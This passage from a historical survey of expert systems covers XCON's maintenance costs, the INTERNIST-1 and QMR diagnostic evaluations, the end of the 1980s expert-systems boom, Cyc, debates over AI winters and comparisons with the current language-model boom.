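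Yen, Juang and MacGregor argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large rule bases are hard to understand and modify because nobody has properly specified what each rule is for. PUT-UB-MODULE-6 is easy to read, but a reader can't tell from its text why the panel check comes at that point or which other rules rely on it. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* links the difficulty to general-purpose tools such as OPS5, which let developers organise their rules however they liked and proved difficult to maintain.

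DEC responded by starting to write XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule language. RIME divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range instead of having to understand all of it. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, but the successor was still under construction, so their study cannot show whether upkeep became cheaper. The decision to replace the language is firmer evidence of the maintenance problem, because DEC began rewriting a program that gave good results so that people could go on changing it.

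McDermott had expected XCON to keep making mistakes indefinitely. He worried that some of its supporters thought of it as an ordinary program, which could one day be free of bugs, rather than as an expert, which would never be finished.

### Accuracy and savings

XCON became much more accurate after 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and reached an accuracy of 95% to 98%. That range is plausible after six years of corrections, but it depends on what counted as an error. A wrong cable length and a layout that no technician could build are both errors, but only the second would stop production.

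The same notes say that XCON "was reckoned to be saving DEC $25M a year", but not who made the estimate. Neither McDermott's history nor Polit's account, both by people with first-hand knowledge, gives a savings figure. If the 80,000 orders had been spread evenly over seven years, $25 million a year would come to about $2,200 an order. That is not absurd for machines with 90 components, but it doesn't show whether the figure allows for the salaries of the people who maintained the rules. The evidence that XCON was useful is better than the evidence for any particular amount saved. DEC used it for years, extended it to new products, hired and trained staff to maintain it, and paid for a successor.

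### Configuration after XCON

In the second half of the 1980s, as the wider market for expert systems began to fail, DEC kept building them for configuration. Members of its team reviewed ten years of this work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. By then, XCON was one of a core group of such systems. Westinghouse also used a rule-based program, VT, to configure elevators. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann compared XCON's architecture with those of three other configurators in order to design tools specifically for configuration, which would give developers more structure than a general rule language.

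*A Short History of Configuration Technologies* (Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues) describes the move from rule-based configurators to model-based ones, and then to mainstream configuration packages and toolkits for mass customisation. A model-based configurator keeps its description of the product's parts and the constraints between them separate from the procedure that finds a valid combination. An engineer can therefore add a part to the model without working out when each rule will run. XCON had only partly made this separation, since it kept component facts in a database but mixed the constraints into rules that also controlled the order of work. Because of the advantages of separation, configurators continued to use explicit constraints after companies gave up on large collections of if-then rules.

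DEC's main expense with XCON was keeping up with a changing catalogue, so a test of language models on the same job would have to measure more than accuracy on a fixed set of orders. A language model can take in a description of a new part as ordinary text, without anyone writing a rule for it. The test would have to change the catalogue repeatedly, check every layout against all the limits on slots, power and panel space, and count the hours people spent on corrections after each change.

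## Diagnostic programs tested on hard medical cases, 1982–1999

MYCIN and XCON each worked in a small field, where several hundred rules covered most of what came up. Jack Myers, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh until 1970, wanted a program that could diagnose patients across all of internal medicine. He explained in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that nobody could learn all of it any longer, and that busy physicians often failed to think of the right diagnosis, especially an unusual one, even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. The project also tested the knowledge thesis on a larger scale, because the program would need knowledge of hundreds of diseases instead of a few kinds of infection.

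Myers worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine. Myers talked through dozens of published cases, explaining every step, and Pople wrote programs to imitate the reasoning. The first version contained a lot of anatomy and physiology, but it ran slowly and often got stuck in loops, so they removed most of that detail. The basic design of the program, which they called INTERNIST-1, dates from 1972.

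### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

INTERNIST-1 stored medical knowledge as disease profiles instead of if-then rules. Each profile listed the findings that can occur in patients with a disease, including symptoms, laboratory results and facts such as age. The profiles came from specialists and the medical literature. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported that the knowledge base covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years of work.

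The program relied on three numbers, which it converted into points. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a finding points to a particular disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import, also from 1 to 5, measures how much a finding needs to be explained, whatever the disease. All three were judgements, because the medical literature seldom contained measured figures.

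| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Alcoholic hepatitis is an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. Suppose a patient has a history of chronic alcoholism (evoking strength 2), jaundice (1), small spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (2) and fever (0). The program gives the disease 10 + 4 + 10 + 1 = 25 points. Most patients with the disease have been vomiting, so if this patient has not, the program subtracts 15. If the patient also has a massively enlarged spleen, which the disease's profile does not list and which has an import of 5, the program subtracts another 40, and the score falls to −30.

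The spleen finding might come from a second disease, since patients often have several. The program therefore had to decide which diseases on its list were competing explanations and which could occur together. It treated two diseases as competitors if the findings one left unexplained were a subset of those the other left unexplained. For example, in a patient with jaundice and a swollen big toe, hepatitis and gallstones would compete because both could explain the jaundice and neither could explain the toe. Hepatitis and gout would not compete, because each explains a finding that the other does not.

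INTERNIST-1 accepted the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Pople and Myers chose 90 because it was slightly more than the 80 points a disease received for a finding that occurs in only that disease. If the lead was smaller, the program asked questions, starting with the patient's history and moving on to expensive or risky tests only when other questions ran out. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that this disease could explain and started again on the rest. It gave bonus points to diseases related to the one it had accepted, but it could never withdraw a diagnosis.

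### Nineteen case records from 1969

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a famous series of medical puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes regularly. In each, a physician who has not treated the patient receives the history and early test results, reasons aloud to a diagnosis, and then learns what the pathologists found. The Pittsburgh group had already used cases from other years to improve the program, so it took the test cases from 1969, a year it had not used, and froze the knowledge base.

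Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. They argued that a case with a missing diagnosis would not be a fair test, since the program could not name it. That is reasonable for testing the scoring method. But they estimated that the knowledge base held 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and a physician with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the right diagnosis is in the knowledge base.

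The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The table counts a diagnosis as definitive if the program or physician stated it outright, and as tentative if it headed a list of possibilities.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

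INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the hospital's clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). Of the program's 22 definitive diagnoses, 17 were correct, about the same rate as for the clinicians (23 of 31) and the discussants (29 of 40). The discussants' advantage was that they made far more definitive diagnoses with about the same accuracy.

The count of wrong diagnoses may make the program look more accurate than it was. Miller and colleagues published one consultation, about a woman with liver disease, in which the operator entered 50 positive findings and 15 negative ones. INTERNIST-1 correctly concluded that she had chronic active hepatitis and found two complications of it. The operator then stopped the program because it had covered all the major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have gone on to look for causes of her arthritis and pleurisy. A physician who did not already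 know the diagnoses would not have known when to stop. If the operators did the same in the other cases, the program had fewer chances to make a wrong diagnosis.

INTERNIST-1's most common fault, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program accepted hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in liver failure, and took it to explain the patient's low potassium. Low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease's profile did not distinguish its causes from its effects. In another case something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program diagnosed liver cancer instead of an inflamed pancreas because it could not work out which organ was responsible. The anatomical information that Pople and Myers had removed to make the program fast enough might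 have helped.

INTERNIST-1 also double-counted related findings, as MYCIN did. People with too much of a certain bile pigment in the blood usually have it in the urine too, but the program gave full points for each, which favoured the most common explanation. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Four commercial programs and 105 cases

INTERNIST-1 ran on large shared computers and required exact phrases from its own vocabulary, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. In the 1980s the Pittsburgh group adapted INTERNIST-1's knowledge base for a personal-computer program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which accepted abbreviations. By the early 1990s QMR had several commercial rivals. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, also ranked diseases by weighted links to findings. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' theorem to calculate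 the probability of a disease from how common it is and how often each finding occurs in patients with and without it.

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared all four programs. Ten specialists wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients and ranked the reasonable diagnoses for each. The researchers entered the cases in each program's own vocabulary and compared its diagnoses with the specialists' lists. The main results, unlike those of the Pittsburgh test, included cases whose diagnoses were missing from a program's knowledge base.

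The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and every program left out more than half of the diagnoses that the specialists thought reasonable. The rank of the correct diagnosis also mattered, since few physicians would read to the end of a long list. QMR placed it among the first five in 35% of the cases.

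An editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C, which fits these scores. Each program missed the correct diagnosis in at least three cases out of ten, and in the others a physician would have had to pick it out from mostly irrelevant suggestions. *A Follow-Up Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Umscheid and Hanson, 2012) raised the grade only to C+.

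Each program's list included about two diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. Myers had wanted to give busy physicians this kind of help. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, which implies that users need much of the expertise the programs are supposed to supply.

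Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) reanalyzed the same cases in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. They found that programs were more likely to list the correct diagnosis when their knowledge bases contained it, but that longer lists were no more likely to include it. The relationships among the performance measures varied between programs, and no program scored best on every measure, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden much of how the programs differed.

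### QMR and 154 hospital patients

Specialists had selected puzzling cases for these tests. In 1995 and 1996, physicians at a teaching hospital in Calgary, Canada, tested QMR on more ordinary patients. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive admissions and kept the 154 patients who had been referred with an undiagnosed illness and whose diagnoses the hospital later confirmed. Two physicians extracted the information available at referral, leaving out the admitting doctors' impressions. Two others, who were familiar with QMR but not expert in it, separately entered the findings without knowing the final diagnoses.

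QMR ranked the correct diagnosis among its first five in 62 cases (40%) for one operator and 56 (36%) for the other. The six-case difference could easily be chance, so the choice of operator made little difference to the overall score. Because both operators worked from the same extracts, this was only a mild test of how much the score depended on data entry. Physicians who had to examine a patient and decide what to record would probably have differed more. The operators may also have succeeded on different patients.

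The amount of information entered seems to have mattered more than who entered it. In an earlier test, QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five for 93% of 27 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, after the operator had entered all the final examination and test results. The patients were different, so the gap between 93% and the later test's 40% cannot be attributed to information alone. But physicians need help before those results are available.

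Gaps in the knowledge base explain only a minority of the failures in Calgary. QMR's knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis for 137 of the 154 patients. The more successful operator had 92 failures, and in 75 of them the disease was in the knowledge base but QMR ranked it too low or did not list it. For a woman with fever, nausea and lower abdominal pain, QMR produced more than 200 possibilities and ranked the right one, an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, 156th. It could do very well with a rare disease if the findings were distinctive, and it ranked an unusual bacterial infection of the chest wall first. The knowledge thesis therefore needs qualifying, because a program can contain the right knowledge and still fail to single out the disease when the evidence is vague.

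### What physicians did with the suggestions

These studies all scored the program's list of diagnoses, although physicians were meant to use the list and then decide for themselves. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) measured whether physicians' own diagnoses improved after they consulted QMR or Iliad. The 216 participants came from three universities that had not developed either program. A third were faculty physicians, a third senior residents, and a third final-year medical students. Each took nine cases from a set of 36, listed possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs, and then wrote a second list.

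The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of 5.9 percentage points. After using the program, participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases, about 20% of those where they had initially missed it. They dropped it in 117 cases, about 15% of those where they had already listed it.

The study had no control group that wrote a second list without a computer, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the case again, and some of the losses may have been ordinary changes of mind. This is less of a problem when comparing the two programs, since users of both wrote a second list. QMR had a larger effect than Iliad even though it covered fewer diseases (623 against 920), so wider coverage did not by itself make a program more helpful.

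Students improved more than residents and faculty, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Students had more to gain from a reminder, and apparently they could recognise enough of the good suggestions to benefit, although Berner and colleagues' advice that users should be able to recognise irrelevant suggestions might have led one to expect more benefit for experienced physicians. Berner (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, also found signs that a program worked mainly as a prompt. Physicians did better on the cases the program had handled well in an earlier study.

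### Which cases stayed unpublished

Researchers later tested language models on some of these cases, but a model's training text may have included a published case along with its answer. The Massachusetts General Hospital records are all published, so this is a risk for any that appeared before a model's training ended. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* used 326 more recent records from the same series.

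Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) state in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that the 105 cases from 1994 have never been publicly released, to keep them usable as a test. They used six of the cases in a trial with physicians and a language model. They avoided simple cases and exceedingly rare diseases, updated the format of the laboratory results, and replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, such as a "purple, red, lacy rash". Scores on these six edited cases are therefore not directly comparable with the 52% to 71% that the older programs achieved on all 105.

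Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, reused all 36 cases from the 1999 study. They had received the cases from the developers more than 20 years earlier, had never used them to build DXplain, and found no sign of them online. Definitive tests, later follow-up or autopsies had established the diagnoses. The case writers had removed any information that would have made the answer obvious, and had listed acceptable synonyms for each diagnosis so that marking required less judgement. The main weakness of the set is its small size, since one more correct answer raises a score by almost three percentage points.

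## Why the expert systems boom ended, 1985–1995

QMR and its rivals went on sale as the wider expert systems business, which had grown very fast, was failing. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the 1980s with the present AI boom, puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. Within ten years, many of the specialist vendors had closed or turned to other work. People have blamed the programs, the customers, the computers and the sales talk, and the evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

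### Shells, LISP machines and the Fifth Generation

The best-known new companies were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and the Carnegie Group. They offered consulting and sold shells, which, like EMYCIN, were inference engines without any rules. Customers were supposed to add their own knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum cofounded three companies, and John McDermott, XCON's author, founded the Carnegie Group. Two MIT spinoffs sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run LISP, the language of most AI research. Large companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built expert systems for their own use.

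Governments added to the excitement. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason logically and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan could overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and, according to Communications of the ACM, called for a national plan modelled on the space shuttle programme. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain and Europe set up their own programmes. The results disappointed the sponsors. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals.

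The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is a transcript of a discussion of the decline among people who had founded or worked for expert system companies. Feigenbaum rejected the idea that the boom ended because the Japanese threat faded. He said DARPA had used the Japanese project as an excuse to get money for AI research that it wanted to continue anyway. Brad Allen, formerly of Inference, thought government money had done harm by giving companies a false picture of demand. A month after his company shipped its product, it was taking in a million dollars a month, but the buyers were early adopters who wanted to find out what the technology could do. Once they knew, they decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

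### A small market and a survey of survivors

The industry's size was uncertain even at the time. Paul Harmon, a newsletter editor, surveyed vendors and customers about their business every year. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) gives his estimates of what American tool vendors earned.

| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 |
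| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 |
| LISP-based tools | 20 | 22.5 |
| Tools for particular problems | 3 | 6 |
| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 |

Harmon warned that none of his specific numbers was likely to be correct, and a rival firm's estimates were about twice as high. Still, his table makes a sudden collapse seem unlikely. Several vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, but the survivors' income was rising. Harmon announced that the "AI winter" was over and expected tool sales to grow by about a third in 1990. However, the sales he reported were tiny compared with what investors had hoped for. Wall Street had expected a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

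Customers kept building systems after the first vendors failed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found reports of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. But people usually write about a system when it is new and they are pleased with it, so this count does not show how long the systems lasted.

For "Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?", Gill (1995) surveyed by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. His analysis suggested that the short-lived systems had generally not failed to meet their technical or economic goals. The most significant causes were that users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from development to maintenance,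 or the company's priorities changed.

Gill's survey is the best evidence on the decline because it followed particular systems instead of how vendors fared. But the survey did not compare these systems with ordinary software, which companies also discard, and some of them might have disappeared within five years whatever their design. People who built or sponsored a program may also prefer to blame management for its end. The causes are less purely managerial than they sound. If only the original developers can predict what a new rule will do, their departure is a personnel problem, but the program's design makes it much worse.

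### Which explanations hold up

Cheap general-purpose computers destroyed the LISP machine business. Workstations from Sun, Apollo and others had far more customers, and the specialised machines could not keep up with them. But inference engines did not need special hardware. A British survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins supported the view that shells for personal computers dominated business use in Britain, while American workstation software had made very little impact. Cheaper computers should have helped expert systems, and the doubling of mainframe tool sales in 1989 suggests that for a while they did. Yet Harmon recalled in 2018 that the vendors of personal-computer and mainframe tools eventually faded too. The change in hardware explains why the LISP companies got into trouble first, but not why the other vendors later declined.

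The field's inflated promises are easy to document, partly because insiders complained about them. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) sketched a worst case in which the startups failed, the military programme collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. The market researchers at INPUT (1985) expected AI to be overrated at first and undervalued later, a pattern Ada Lovelace had noticed in reactions to new inventions in the 19th century. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik of Xerox (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that DEC had almost cancelled XCON three times, because the word "expert" led people to expect a program that made no mistakes from the start. But the consultants Butler Cox (1987) encouraged haste, telling clients that many organisations would have only a limited time to gain an advantage from expert systems.

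Disappointed expectations can explain why investors and research sponsors withdrew. They explain less about what happened to the systems in Gill's survey, because those systems had met their goals and their owners could judge them directly.

Brittleness, the explanation that AI researchers usually give, seldom appears as a direct cause. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002), in which Nokia developers reviewed eight of their own systems, includes one case. CabCon, which designed cables, could not produce a wide enough range of structures and had no graphical interface for correcting its proposals. It never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use. Brittleness probably did more damage indirectly, by forcing builders to keep each system narrow. According to Feigenbaum's notes for the 2018 meeting, a broad system was not powerful enough, and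 a narrow one had too few users to pay for it.

Most of the cost of a narrow system was in its rules, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck explains much of why the boom ended. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an enthusiast for AI, what message he should take back to America. "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," the man replied. Teknowledge's work for the finance arm of General Motors shows both the value of the knowledge and the labour involved. Only two people there could tell from a car dealer's books that the business was heading for bankruptcy. Shortly before Teknowledge's program was ready for testing, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When the program was run on that dealer's earlier books, it detected the trouble about a year before the bankruptcy. This story is founder Denny Brown's recollection of a test on one dealer whose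 fate was already known, so it is not evidence of general accuracy. Brown also said that such projects needed graduates with a Stanford master's degree in AI, and there were never many of those.

The shell companies had left their customers to supply the knowledge, which was the expensive part. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said. His own thesis that a program's power comes from its knowledge should have been a warning, because it implies that an empty shell is the least valuable part of an expert system. Douglas Lenat, who had advised Inference, put more of the blame on the tools. By his account, customers generally began by switching off the advanced features of Inference's main product because they did not understand them, and what remained was not quite worth the money.

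Companies also had to pay to maintain an expert system for as long as they used it. DEC could afford this. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and Feigenbaum put the upkeep of XCON at $2.7 million a year, a small fraction of the savings DEC claimed. Few companies had such a valuable use for rules, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. Nokia had the same difficulty on a smaller scale with RFT, a program meant to pass experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits on to beginners. The developers built a prototype fairly easily, but updating the rules became a problem, and the program was too inflexible for a design process in which the goals kept changing. The part that lasted was its drawing interface, which contained no expert knowledge.

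Some programs were correct and affordable but still unwelcome. Nokia Planner could schedule a project's tasks automatically, but most users preferred to move them around by hand. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little time. In large companies, the main obstacle was often the department that ran the computers. When Feigenbaum tried to move a system from Shell's research group into its regular operations, the manager in charge thought he was crazy to suggest adding LISP, having struggled to get approval for the software he already had. Such departments feared anything that might interrupt daily business, and they had no use for an expert system that didn't work with the company's databases.

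Relational databases had a similar early history to expert systems but succeeded. They too came from research laboratories, had startups with close links to universities, and were hard to install. The founders at the 2018 meeting agreed that large software packages often cost several times their purchase price to set up. But every company already kept records and could use the same database software, with a common query language, so vendors could spread their high costs over a huge market. Each expert system needed new knowledge, for a task that perhaps a few dozen people performed. This narrow scope and the labour of writing and maintaining rules kept the market for expert systems small, and the other causes made matters worse.

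### Rules under other names

Rule engines largely survived where somebody had already written the rules down, as would be expected if collecting knowledge was the main difficulty. Harmon described a later business in which consultants rewrote the procedures in company manuals as if-then rules and ran them on an inference engine. The customers were mostly financial companies and governments, and Wells Fargo reportedly had 300 people working on rules. Several of the vendors were old expert system companies that had spent the 1990s looking for other products to sell.

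Other products also absorbed the technique. At a tutorial Feigenbaum gave in the mid-1980s, visitors from the database company Oracle asked whether that was all he had, and said they could put it inside their own system. Rule processing later became a feature of Oracle and other databases. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that what people called expert systems in the 1980s became "business logic" in the 1990s, and that rules were central to the new field of network security.

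Expert systems were hard to keep up to date even when their rules came from written documents. MATIAS, one of the Nokia group's systems, assessed farm loans for a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge was already in documents about loan policies and state subsidies, but encoding it still took a few thousand rules, which its developers had the usual trouble checking and maintaining. The bank nevertheless used it for years. People can settle a dispute about a lending rule by looking up the official text, which is seldom possible with an engineer's judgement.

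### Hubert Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the bottleneck was more than a matter of labour. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that experts do not normally follow rules. A learner driver may be told to change gear at a certain speed. With practice, the driver also considers the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and eventually changes gear without deciding to. The brothers divided this progress into five stages, from novice to expert. Beginners apply rules that take no account of the situation, while experts recognise similarities to situations they have met before and see at once what to do.

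An expert asked for rules will therefore give the ones beginners use, or invent a justification afterwards. A program built from those rules should perform like a competent beginner who never forgets or gets tired. Collecting more rules would not close the gap, because the expert's skill does not consist of rules. XCON's history gives this some support, since DEC's specialists recalled many exceptions only when McDermott showed them a faulty layout.

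Defenders of expert systems could reply that MYCIN had matched specialists in its blinded test and that XCON had impressed DEC's reviewers. A program that produces answers as good as an expert's has matched the expert at that task, even if it reaches them differently. This reply refutes any claim that rules can never equal specialists. Dreyfus answered that XCON was competing with people who were not using intuition, because configuring a computer involves so many combinations that even experienced editors rely on rules of thumb.

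MYCIN is a harder case for Dreyfus, since choosing treatment for meningitis is ordinary medical expertise. But he thought rules could not pick out what matters in a situation, and humans did that step in MYCIN's test. INTERNIST-1, which covered far more of medicine, fell well short of the experts.

His argument and the results are compatible if rules can match experts only where somebody can first reduce the situation to a fixed list of facts. The argument concerns rules that people state explicitly, so it does not apply in the same way to programs that learn from examples. According to lecture slides by the historian Thomas Haigh, attacks by Dreyfus and others were part of the reason AI researchers of the 1970s focused more on representing knowledge.

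### Cyc, or common sense by hand

Lenat drew the opposite conclusion and set out to collect vastly more knowledge. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 at a consortium formed to help American industry compete with Japan. Two years later, he and two colleagues proposed using common-sense knowledge to overcome brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. When specialised knowledge isn't enough for an unusual case, a person can use general knowledge or an analogy, but an expert system can't. MYCIN, for example, might have recommended more than an antibiotic for the cholera patient if it had known that people die when they lose too much fluid.

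Common sense was also supposed to make further knowledge easier to add. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Whether Cyc reached that point is therefore a reasonable test of the project.

Cyc had grown to 1.5 million terms by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and a later count gave 30 million rules. A private company took it over in 1994 and continued to develop and license it, so Cyc outlived the tool vendors of the 1980s. But more than three decades after the project began, Lenat's team was still adding terms and explaining the relationships between them.

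One obstacle was keeping a large knowledge base consistent. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program whose rules implied that a cheese was both safe and unsafe could prove any other claim. A small rule base can avoid contradictions, but a store of general knowledge has to record both that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. Cyc's builders divided its knowledge base into contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent. This keeps the logic sound, but a person or program must then choose the right context for each question, which often takes common sense.

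Lenat never accepted that the approach had failed. At the 2018 meeting, when a former colleague in the industry said he had wanted to last long enough to find out whether he was right, Lenat compared himself to the ant in the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, he argued that Cyc's explicit chains of reasoning made its answers easier to trust than a language model's, and that the two kinds of program should be combined. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed endless additions and could not improve by itself. Senator counts it among the benefits of the boom, as an attempt to write down knowledge that many fields could share.

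Cyc fairly clearly did not remove the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Even after decades of hand entry, it could not take over the work of entering knowledge. The evidence on whether it reduced brittleness is much weaker, because the size of its knowledge base does not measure robustness. A proper test would give an expert system cases from the edge of its field and compare its failures with and without Cyc's knowledge.

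### How cold the winter was

Histories of AI often describe the 1980s as the second of two cycles, each ending in an "AI winter" of lost funding and interest. Senator follows this account and dates the first winter from a critical British report of 1973. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes that the first winter happened. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, the worst years of that supposed winter. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories that depended on DARPA may well have suffered. Since their members and graduates wrote many of the memoirs, people may have mistaken those laboratories' troubles for the whole field's.

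Haigh accepts that the AI winter of the late 1980s was real, but it did not affect everyone equally. Startups lost their investors quickly, and grants became harder to get. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. However, Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Conference attendance is also a poor measure of whether the technology worked, since it depends on fashion and company travel budgets.

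Haigh's revision affects predictions based on the 1980s. Two or more AI winters would suggest a cycle, with another bust due. If there was only one, the pattern rests on a single case, and a forecast depends on whether the causes of that winter are present again.

### Senator's comparison with the language model boom

Senator sees language models as another way to capture knowledge, using text from the internet instead of interviews with specialists. To him, the enthusiasm looks similar to that for expert systems, but far larger. The first conference of the main American AI association, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. At its 2025 conference, 264 titles mentioned large language models, up from two in 2023. Both booms also relied on specialised hardware. He advises researchers to be careful about their claims, to start from a customer's problem instead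 of a technology, and to expect that AI will often be most useful as one component of a larger system.

He grants that language models differ from expert systems in several ways. They have far more knowledge than any expert system, though nobody has checked that knowledge and it is hard to inspect. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, against about $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. LISP machines were produced in small numbers and sold mainly to research laboratories, whereas the makers of today's AI chips are among the richest companies in the world, and their products work with customers' other computing systems. AI is also widely used, and 78% of organisations were already using it for at least one function.

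Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, funding disappears and researchers avoid the technology's name. He thinks the expert systems boom ended this way. In realism, expectations fall slowly until people understand what the technology can do and use it where it works. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out explosion.

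Poor integration and careless promises can hurt any technology, including language models. But the bottleneck that made expert systems so expensive largely disappears when a program learns from existing text, and the small market that defeated the shell vendors is not a problem for a language model that can serve millions of users in many fields. These last two causes of the decline have the most evidence behind them, which weakens the case for expecting language models to end the same way.

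Senator also cites a finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. This figure is not comparable with the record of the 1980s, because Gill studied applications already in a commercial catalogue, while a pilot is an experiment that a company may abandon within months. Comparing the two booms would require listing the language model applications that companies now use regularly, then surveying their owners in five years.

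## Hand-written rules against statistical learning, 1972–2012

The shell vendors of the 1980s left their customers to collect knowledge from specialists, and the work involved did much to end the boom. A program can also get knowledge from records of past cases, by calculating how often a symptom goes with a disease, or a sound with a word. Researchers were building such programs before MYCIN had any rules, and over the next forty years several groups tested them against specialists or against programs built from specialists' knowledge.

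### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds ran a diagnostic program on 304 patients who arrived at one surgical unit with sudden abdominal pain. The program used data from real patients rather than rules. It stored how common each of seven conditions was and how often each finding occurred in people with that condition. For a new patient, it multiplied the frequency of each condition by the frequencies of all the patient's findings among people with that condition, then scaled the results to add up to 1. For example, a finding that occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of patients with harmless pain multiplies the odds of appendicitis relative to harmless pain by four. This method, simple Bayes, assumes that findings occur independently within each disease.

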